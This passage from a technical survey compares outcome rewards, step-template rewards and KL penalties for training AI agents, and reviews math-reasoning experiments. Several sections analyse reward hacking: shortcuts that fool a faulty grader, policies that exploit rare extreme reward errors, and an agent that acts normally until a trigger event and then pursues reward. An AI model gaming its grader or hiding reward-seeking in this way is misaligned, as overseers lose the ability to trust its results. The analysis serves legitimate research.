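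Of the two measures, only the advantage is safe to add up as a reward. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The agent first chooses route A or route B and gets no immediate reward. On route A, a good second action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. On route B, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy used to compute the scores always chooses A and then the bad action.

| Agent's plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
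|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on the Q-values would choose route B and lose 1/3 of the available reward. The sum of Q-values counts part of route B's reward twice, first as an expectation and then when the agent earns it. The advantages leave out the reward already expected under the policy, so their sum equals the true reward minus the policy's average reward, a constant that is zero in this example.

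This result is closely related to the shaping theorem. An advantage equals the original immediate reward plus the change in the policy's expected future reward, averaged over the possible next states. That change is a potential-based bonus, with the policy's expected future reward as the potential.

For the refund agent, S would score as well as C if the scoring policy succeeded equally often after either, even if nobody had listed S as a substitute. Looking up the order before verifying the customer would also bring no penalty, because the final database is the same. Advantage scores remove the penalty for taking a new route, but they also can't catch errors that the outcome check misses.

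### What a reward can express

A reward cannot express some preferences if it is based on too little information. For example, an outcome reward based only on the final database cannot express the privacy rule.

Scoring each step isn't always enough either. Suppose the agent must send the identity code and the refund notice through the same channel, either email or phone. The reward for each message depends only on that message and its channel. Both consistent combinations should earn more than both mixed ones:

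- The consistent totals are code by email + notice by email, and code by phone + notice by phone.
- The mixed totals are code by email + notice by phone, and code by phone + notice by email.

The two consistent totals add up to the same four rewards as the two mixed totals, so they cannot both be larger than the mixed ones. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that no ordinary state-based reward can express certain preferences over trajectories.

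The remedy is to include more of the past in the state, as a reward machine does. A language-model agent's state usually contains its whole transcript, so a reward computed from the transcript could easily compare the two channels. The problem remains for any scoring rule that discards that information, including a template that records only event names.

Absolute prohibitions are harder to enforce through rewards. Suppose a successful refund earns 1 point and each privacy violation loses 2. A 5% risk of a violation then lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so taking that risk increases the expected reward overall if it raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. A larger penalty raises that threshold, but with any finite penalty, a large enough gain would still justify some small risk.

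Adding up step scores can also reward getting most steps right over completing the whole task. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%. Suppose instead that one agent makes exactly one fatal error in every attempt, while another gets all 100 steps right in half its attempts and 90 right in the other half. A sum of step scores would favour the first agent, which averages 99 correct steps but never succeeds, over the second, which averages 95 but succeeds half the time.

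### How many attempts the learner needs

A reward can have the right optimum and still be too slow to learn from to be useful. Step feedback seems to have a clear advantage in learning speed, but the size of that advantage depends on the agent's task and the data it has.

Jia and colleagues studied a learner that works from recorded attempts. With outcome data, it sees only each attempt's total reward. It can fit a model that divides each total among the steps, then use any method designed for step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

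H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K ÷ δ) ÷ N)

For a fixed number of candidate reward models and a fixed chance of failure, the number of recorded attempts the learner needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the cube of the number of steps and to C, a measure of coverage. Each state and action has a ratio of how often the policy reaches it to how often the recorded data do, and C is the largest of these ratios.

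Surprisingly, it is enough for the data to cover individual states and actions. Suppose there are two actions at each of 20 steps, the data contain every combination equally often, and earlier choices don't affect later states. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data at each step, so C is 2. But that policy's complete trajectory appears in only one in 1,048,576 recorded attempts. Earlier analyses based on whole trajectories would have used 1,048,576 instead of 2.

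A model fitted only to totals could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, and the total would still fit. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do limited damage when the data reach the same state by many paths. The errors made before that state must add up to nearly the same amount on every path, or the totals would not fit.

This argument depends on different trajectories reaching the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in the usual token-by-token description of a language model, the state contains everything written so far. Two different transcripts then never lead to the same state, and C becomes as large as the whole-trajectory ratio. A refund agent would avoid this problem if its state consisted only of the database and the current stage of the task, provided that state contained everything relevant to future rewards.

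Their step rewards are also narrower than human judgements of steps, because each is only the part of the total reward that the agent earned at that step. If a refund is scored only at the end, all the earlier step rewards are zero, and recording them would add no information.

An agent that gathers its own data must also explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for learning from outcome rewards in this setting. It needs roughly H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards, again under a coverage condition. They also construct tasks of only two steps in which the reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² under step rewards but exponentially with d under outcome rewards. They warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration, since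 a wrong model can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

Several results from 2026 favour step-by-step information more strongly. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a learner that must predict an expert's final answer. The number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the length of the expert's reasoning if it sees every step, but if it sees only the answers, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class of possible experts. Both results assume that the class is simple enough to learn.

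Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compares two ways of training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo's theorem puts the ratio between the number of examples needed with outcome labels and the number needed with step labels at about

n ÷ ln n

for chains of n steps. This is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The argument imagines n reasoners that succeed equally often but are each unusually error-prone at a different step. Final answers give little information about which step is weak, whereas step labels point to it directly. The gap exists only if reasoners can produce the same distribution of answers through different steps.

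This ratio comes from the separate argument about the hidden weak step, not from the theorem's two printed error bounds alone, which differ only by logarithmic factors. Guo also measured a ratio of 4.8 on competition mathematics problems that averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after adjusting for errors in the step labels. The measurement supports a moderate advantage for step labels at that length, but one average length can't establish how the advantage grows with length.

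Emadi obtains a much larger gap for a different job, deciding from final results whether an early step was good or bad. The two versions of the step lead to different states, and Δ² measures that difference. Later steps blur it, so that at most a fraction η survives each one. If d steps remain and the test may have a total error of ε, the number of attempts must be at least

(1 − ε)² ÷ (η^d × Δ²)

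If each later step has a 10% chance of repairing a bad state and a 10% chance of spoiling a good one, η is 0.64, and ten such steps multiply the required number of attempts by about 87. Emadi calculates that a million attempts with Δ² = 0.1 would be enough to assess steps up to about 110 from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 from the end if η is 0.7. Extra attempts from the same point help less when their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones. Checking intermediate results shortens the distance over which the signal fades, and spacing the checks evenly works best if every step weakens the signal equally.

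An early mistake that nothing later can repair doesn't fade in this way. Refunding the wrong customer, for example, would still be visible in the final database 50 steps later. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about models that reason before judging whether an answer is correct. A reward for judging the result correctly also favours reasoning that tracks the steps if correct steps almost completely determine the result, but it may not if the connection is loose. The early order lookup is only loosely connected to the result, because the refund succeeds anyway.

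| Analysis | Learner's job | Possible benefit of step information | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Choose a policy from recorded attempts | At most a polynomial factor in length | Data cover the relevant states and actions |
| Chen and colleagues | Choose a policy by exploring | Small with good coverage, exponential in the number of features in some tasks | Depends on coverage and on the form of the reward |
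| Hanneke and colleagues | Predict an expert's final answer | From none to linear in length | One correct answer per question |
| Guo | Judge chains of reasoning | About n ÷ ln n | Different steps can give the same answers |
| Emadi | Judge an early step | Exponential in distance from the end | Later steps blur the difference |

These results are compatible. The bound from Jia and colleagues easily allows a ratio of 6.7, since a polynomial factor can be large (the cube of 20 is 8,000). Emadi's exponential gap arises where Jia and colleagues' coverage condition fails because C grows exponentially with length. Emadi's assumptions are probably more realistic for long transcripts that rarely pass through the same state, provided that later steps obscure earlier mistakes.

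### Wrong templates and faulty graders

None of these analyses shows that matching a template is as useful as having correct step labels. Jia and colleagues use pieces of the true reward, and Guo uses labels that record whether each step is correct. In Hanneke and colleagues' theorem, the steps come from the expert whose answers define success. Those steps are closer to a template, but one that is correct by definition. Hanneke and colleagues note that tasks with several correct outputs, such as different proofs of one theorem, would need a more general measure of error.

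Guo allows for random mistakes in step labels. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the advantage of step labels is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². For 20 steps, an error rate of about 31% would cancel the predicted 6.7-fold advantage. A template that omits S instead marks the same valid step as wrong every time, so more data would teach the agent to avoid S more reliably.

Suppose C becomes unreliable, so that the expected route's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, while the route through S still succeeds 90% of the time. Switching to S would then raise the success rate by 30 points. If the developer keeps training the agent with λ = 0.5, switching lowers the match reward by the equivalent of 10 points under alignment fitness, so the agent does better by using S. Under an exact match, the reduction is 50 points, so it is optimal to keep using the unreliable tool. The policy that maximises the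 combined reward has a success rate at most λ(1 − m) below that of the most successful route, where m is that route's match.

Small errors in learned step scores can matter too. When the scores estimate advantages, Jia and colleagues limit the loss to twice the number of steps, times the square root of a coverage ratio, times the typical error in the scores, plus any shortfall in the training itself. With 20 steps, a coverage ratio of 4 and a typical error of 0.01, errors in the scores alone could reduce the total reward by up to 0.8, out of a best possible total of 1. This is a worst case, but with a possible loss that large, the limit guarantees very little.

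A faulty outcome grader can make a bad route look better than a good one. Suppose the expected route succeeds 80% of the time and is graded correctly. A shortcut succeeds only 50% of the time, but the grader also passes 80% of its failures, so it appears to succeed 90% of the time. Under the outcome reward alone, the shortcut is optimal. With a template bonus of λ = 0.5 and a match of 0.6, the shortcut earns 1.2 and the expected route earns 1.3, so the bonus makes the expected route optimal. But a new, correctly graded route that succeeded 90% of the time with the same 0.6 match would also earn 1.2, so the bonus would rule out a real improvement too. And if the shortcut used the expected event names, as trajectory 1 does, its match would be 1 and it would earn 1.4, more than the other two routes.

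## KL penalties and imitation terms in theory

A template bonus discourages an agent from leaving an expected sequence of steps, and a KL penalty does the same for a reference policy. The penalty for an action is larger the less likely the reference policy was to take it.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

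average reward − β × KL(agent ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of ln(p/q) over the agent's own attempts, where p is the agent's probability of making the attempt and q is the reference policy's. Two identical policies have a KL of zero. If the agent always makes an attempt that the reference policy makes one time in ten, the KL is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The weight β sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify departing from the reference policy.

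The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. Let r(y) be the reward for an attempt y, π(y) the agent's probability of making it and π₀(y) the reference policy's. Since r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single average over the agent's attempts:

objective = average of −β × ln[π(y) ÷ (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible attempts, and define a policy

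π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective then equals β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference policy with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring attempts, even if the reward were perfect.

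*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for complete agent trajectories. When tools return random results, which the agent can't control, the formula applies at each step instead, with r(y) replaced by the average future reward minus future penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) works with this version and shows that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is β times the sum of its KL from the optimal policy at each step.

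### A template made of probabilities

Because a trajectory's probability is a product over its steps, its logarithm is a sum. The probabilities of the tools' responses are the same under both policies and cancel. The penalty for a trajectory is therefore β times the sum, over its steps, of

ln(agent's probability of the action ÷ reference policy's probability of the action)

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting the KL penalty into a separate penalty for each token as the common way to estimate it.

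An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how the penalty resembles an adherence reward. At each step,

−KL = average of ln(reference probability of the chosen action) + entropy of the agent's policy

The first term gives a higher score to actions that are more likely under the reference policy, so it acts as an adherence reward whose template is a probability distribution. The entropy term, which ordinary template matching lacks, measures how widely the agent spreads its choices and keeps the agent from always choosing the reference policy's most likely action. The two kinds of reward can also be used together. AlphaStar's training combined its edit-distance reward with a KL penalty towards a policy trained on human games.

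Suppose the refund agent's reference policy checks eligibility with C 90% of the time and with S the other 10%. If both tools lead to success equally often, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps this 9:1 ratio at any β, whereas any template bonus that favours C makes it optimal to use C every time. If faults then reduce C's success rate from 90% to 60%, further training with the KL penalty multiplies the odds of choosing S by exp(0.3/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 20, which raises S's share from 10% to 69%.

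No finite penalty can guarantee that an agent follows an absolute rule. For such rules, Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which sets the probability of every forbidden attempt to zero and rescales the probabilities of the others. A refund agent that matched this target would never look up an order before verifying the customer.

### How rare solutions fare

Suppose one successful action has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every alternative earns 0. The optimal policy takes it with these probabilities:

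| β | exp(1/β) | Optimal probability of the rare action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the action from rare to nearly certain. Its probability is about one half when β equals the reward divided by ln(1/reference probability), which is about 0.072 here. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which changes their scale from one group to the next, so the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* can't be used directly in this formula.

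A solution made of twenty choices, each of which the reference policy makes half the time, has a probability of about one in a million, even though none of its steps is unusual. If many different trajectories succeed, their probabilities add up, and the formula applies to the total.

The table also assumes that nothing else works. If a familiar solution with a reference probability of 1% earns the same reward, it remains 10,000 times as likely as the new one at every β. To become equally likely, the new solution must earn more by

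β × ln(10,000) = 9.2β

or 0.92 at β = 0.1. This is the counterpart of the price λ(1 − m) that a template bonus puts on a new route. It grows slowly with rarity, since a solution that is ten times rarer needs only 2.3β more reward.

These figures describe the optimum, which the agent may never reach. With 16 attempts per question, a one-in-a-million action would appear in about one group of attempts in 62,500. A smaller β strengthens the incentive to repeat the action but doesn't make the first success more likely.

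An agent that finds several solutions may keep only one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove, and only with careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the agent's current probability of reaching that outcome, so that training favours outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

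### Compounding errors in imitation

Pure imitation trains an agent only in situations that the demonstrator reached. After training, the agent's own mistakes can take it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an agent with an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's situations can fall short of the demonstrator by up to about T² × ε over a task of T steps, compared with T × ε if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

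If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and its mistakes are independent, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average in a 20-step attempt. If the first mistake instead made every later step wrong, the average would be about 2. For 40 steps, the averages are 0.4 and 7.2, so in the second case doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. The second case is the worst case, because agents can sometimes recover. A refund agent that mistypes an order number and gets an error message can type it again, provided it has learned how to respond to error messages.

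Training on the agent's own trajectories teaches it to recover from mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents one such method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), as an interactive extension of plain imitation. The agent attempts the task, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the agent trains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the data covers the agent's typical mistakes. If those mistakes are recoverable, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. However, an expert must be available to label whatever situations the agent reaches.

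A stronger model can take the expert's place. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) gives each token the reward

ln(teacher's probability of the token) − ln(agent's probability of the token)

Maximising its average minimises the KL between the agent and the teacher at each point. When the agent generates the trajectories, this is a KL penalty with no outcome reward, and the agent gets feedback on how to continue after its own mistakes.

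Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically provide this practice. For example, in the single-step training of Deng and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, the agent always starts from a point on the reference solution.

The reference policy or teacher must also give sensible guidance in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines reference policies learned from demonstrations, which can become far too certain of their actions in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In one experiment, the researchers kept a reference policy's average actions fixed, at 60% of the best performance, and made its choices less and less variable. The KL penalty and the training updates grew explosively, training became unstable, and the agent performed worse. Because the average actions stayed the same, these problems came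 from the false certainty alone.

### Rare but enormous reward errors

Developers often use a KL penalty to guard against mistakes in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true value plus an error, and shows that the protection depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

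For example, suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. An agent that raises this to one in 100 adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion, and raising that to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The agent can therefore get the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by exploiting more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no true value, because it nearly always behaves like the reference policy.

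With light-tailed errors, a small KL allows only a small gain in measured reward. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models (trained models that score text) and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they acknowledge that errors don't seem to be independent of true value in practice.

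They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Outcome rewards of 0 or 1 and match scores between 0 and 1 therefore avoid it. In other tasks, bounding the reward can distort the goal. In stock trading, for example, an agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

A bounded reward can still be gamed. The optimal policy scales the probabilities of real successes and of false ones that fool the grader by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a task 30% of the time and fools the grader 0.1% of the time, about one success in 300 will be false. On a hard task that it solves once in a million attempts but still fools the grader 0.1% of the time, false successes would outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would fool the grader on that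 task about 96% of the time. A KL penalty therefore protects least on tasks the reference policy rarely solves, which are also where developers most want new solutions.

Early stopping may offer much of the same protection as an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that training with an explicit penalty led to higher measured reward than stopping at the same KL, but no higher true reward.

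### Reference policies that imitate people

A language model's reference policy is usually an imitation of human writers, and staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the writers. Suppose a trusted person never does something and the imitation does it 0.1% of the time. The KL from the person to the imitation is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But an agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL of zero from the imitation and an infinite KL from the person.

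Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a more worrying result about an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Before the event, this predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary explanation, so the data can't distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, its weight is at least about one millionth of the ordinary explanation's. An agent that waits for such an event can then pursue nearly the maximum reward while increasing its KL divergence from the imitator only once, by a limited amount. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

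No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the full theorem. They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and each 256-token conversation had a fixed total KL budget. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the chat went silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than a 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

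In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL of an attempt, because a low average per step can hide a single high-KL switch into bad behaviour.

As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, the KL from this imitator is at least as large as the KL from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues concede that staying this close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

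### Penalties on visited states

Small changes in an agent's actions can also add up to a large change in its situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose measured reward overweights the price of insulin. The agent gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy would, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

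They propose penalising differences in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, χ². It averages, over the agent's visits, the agent's frequency divided by the reference policy's, minus 1. If the measured reward has a correlation of ρ with true reward under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in measured reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) ÷ ρ

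with gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. For a correlation of 0.8 and a measured gain of 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer rules out harm. The theorem also requires that the agent never visits a state or takes an action that the reference policy would never reach.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulations. The figures below are true rewards, where higher is better:

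| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the first row. The ordinary KL penalty barely improved on the reference policy in two of the three tasks, while the penalty on visits helped in all three. However, these results use the penalty weight that scored best on true reward, and a developer wouldn't know the true reward. Visit frequencies are also hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate them.

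For a chatbot that gives a single answer, a penalty on actions is equivalent to a penalty on visited states. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. An agent that takes slightly unusual actions over hundreds of steps would then have a problem like the insulin one.

### KL terms in reasoning models since 2025

Many published methods for training reasoning models now leave out the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omitted it because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It used a rule to check the final answer and assign the reward, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The system scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but the published breakdown of that gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL term.

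Work from 2026 often omits the KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective without a KL term, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains tool use with process supervision, sets the KL weight to zero. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) traces the penalty to the use of learned reward models, which are trained on text from the reference policy and become unreliable far from it. Rule-based answer checks don't have this problem. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

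DAPO leaves out the KL penalty but still clips each update, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round of attempts. Clipping slows the change but doesn't pull the agent back towards its original policy. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room. A token would need about 72 rounds at the 20% limit, or about 53 at 28%, to go from one in a million to one in two, even if the agent sampled it every time.

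Other developers keep the penalty for some tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *APO* (2025) compares training a model for images and text with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned reasoning tasks faster and did better on them for most of training. With it, training was more stable and the model consistently scored higher on general benchmarks.

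Shah and colleagues also found that smaller weights on the KL penalty gave higher scores on mathematics problems. But when they trained on attempts from versions of the model that were several updates old, a common way to save time, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with a weight of 0.005. They note that regularly replacing the reference policy with a newer one can close the gap between training with and without the penalty.

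The strength of a KL penalty depends on how the program estimates KL from samples, as well as on the penalty's weight. Shah and colleagues show that one simple estimate has no effect on average and only adds noise in a separate loss term, but works correctly as part of the reward. GRPO's usual version trains stably but doesn't follow the exact gradient of the intended penalty. At a weight of 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the correct version scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science than one trained with GRPO's version.

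## Training experiments in mathematical reasoning

Rewards for steps and rewards for results are easy to compare in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and written solutions come in steps. In the early experiments, people judged whether each step was correct. Since 2025, researchers have also rewarded models for matching the steps of a teacher's solution, which needs no human labelling.

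### Human judgements of each step

Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each round of training, their most outcome-based version wrote 96 solutions to every problem and then trained on the ones that reached the correct answer. Their most process-based version imitated the dataset's human-written solutions. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

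| Training | How the answer was picked | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
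| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome-based version got nearly as many answers right, using a few tokens of labelled text per problem instead of hundreds, but its reasoning was worse. One of its solutions stated that there are two days in a day and still reached the right number of face masks. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The reasoning error rate of 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

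A reward model trained only on final answers matched human step labels 85% of the time, more often than it matched the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues used this reward model to further train a model that had first learned by imitation. The resulting model gave 12.7% wrong answers, and 3.4% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. With a reward model trained on human step labels, the figures were 12.9% and 3.8%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to good results.

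In an early test, Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge each step on its merits. They also tried labelling steps automatically by matching intermediate numbers. The share of wrong answers was 14.1% with the annotators' labels and 15.9% with the automatic ones.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more human judgements, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. A reward model trained on these labels then ranked as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and its top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct one 72.9% of the time,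 compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

The outcome-trained reward model had learned from different solutions than the step-trained one, and about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which their large reward model labelled in place of humans. The models trained on step labels still performed better. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference because they had too few step labels. But Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that step labels make a reward model better at evaluating finished solutions, but not how much another model would learn from its rewards.

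### Matching a teacher's next step

Deng and colleagues at Google call their method supervised reinforcement learning (SRL). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 hard problems and rewarded it for writing a next step similar to the teacher's. They set aside 60 of the problems to choose the best version of each trained model. They tested the models on three sets of American competition problems (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25) and a set called Minerva Math.

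| Training | Published average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the teacher's whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to the teacher's next step | 27.6 |
| Similarity to the next step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations sharply lowered the model's score, and outcome training afterwards brought it back only to 17.4. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because fine-tuning pushes a small model to reproduce long demonstrations token by token, while SRL lets it reason in its own way before committing to a step. Outcome reward alone left the average score roughly unchanged.

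Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for stepwise similarity, but the seven scores they print for this run average 26.9, so its lead is smaller than their table suggests. The averages in the other rows are correct. The correction matters for the comparison with R³, another method they tested, which averaged 26.6. R³ rewards only the final answer, but makes success easier by starting the model near the end of a teacher's solution and gradually moving the starting point back during training. On these figures, the model gained nearly as much from starting partway through the teacher's solutions as from imitating their steps.

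The tests are also small. An AIME set has 30 problems, so the SRL model's 16.7% on AIME24 in a single attempt means five correct answers, compared with three for outcome reward. Deng and colleagues also report averages over 32 attempts, which are steadier:

| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Outcome reward | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Similarity to the next step | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 |
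| Similarity to the next step, then outcome reward | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 |

On these, stepwise similarity scores 2.1 points higher than outcome reward on AIME24 and slightly lower on the other two. A difference that small can easily arise by chance. In a control run with random rewards in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model's AIME24 score rose from 11.3 to 14.0 after 50 training steps and fell back to 12.3 after 100. The combined run is better evidence for SRL, because it did at least as well as outcome reward on all seven scores. A 3-billion-parameter model also did better with SRL followed by outcome reward, averaging 19.5, compared with 17.7 with outcome reward alone and 16.4 before training.

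The gain also depended on throwing away groups of attempts whose similarity scores barely varied. Without that filter, SRL averaged 24.7, about the same as the untrained model, so a developer who copied only the reward might see no benefit. The comparison with the outcome run is fair because Deng and colleagues gave that run a similar filter. They later applied SRL to software tasks, where agents run commands instead of writing proofs and calculations.

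### Matching the order of reasoning activities

Lee and colleagues' reward, TACReward, compares the order of 20 kinds of reasoning activity in a model's solution with their order in a teacher's, regardless of how the steps are worded. The comparison produces a score between 0 and 1, which is added to the rewards for a correct answer and the right format. A wrong answer whose structure matches the teacher's perfectly can therefore earn as much as a correct answer whose structure doesn't match at all.

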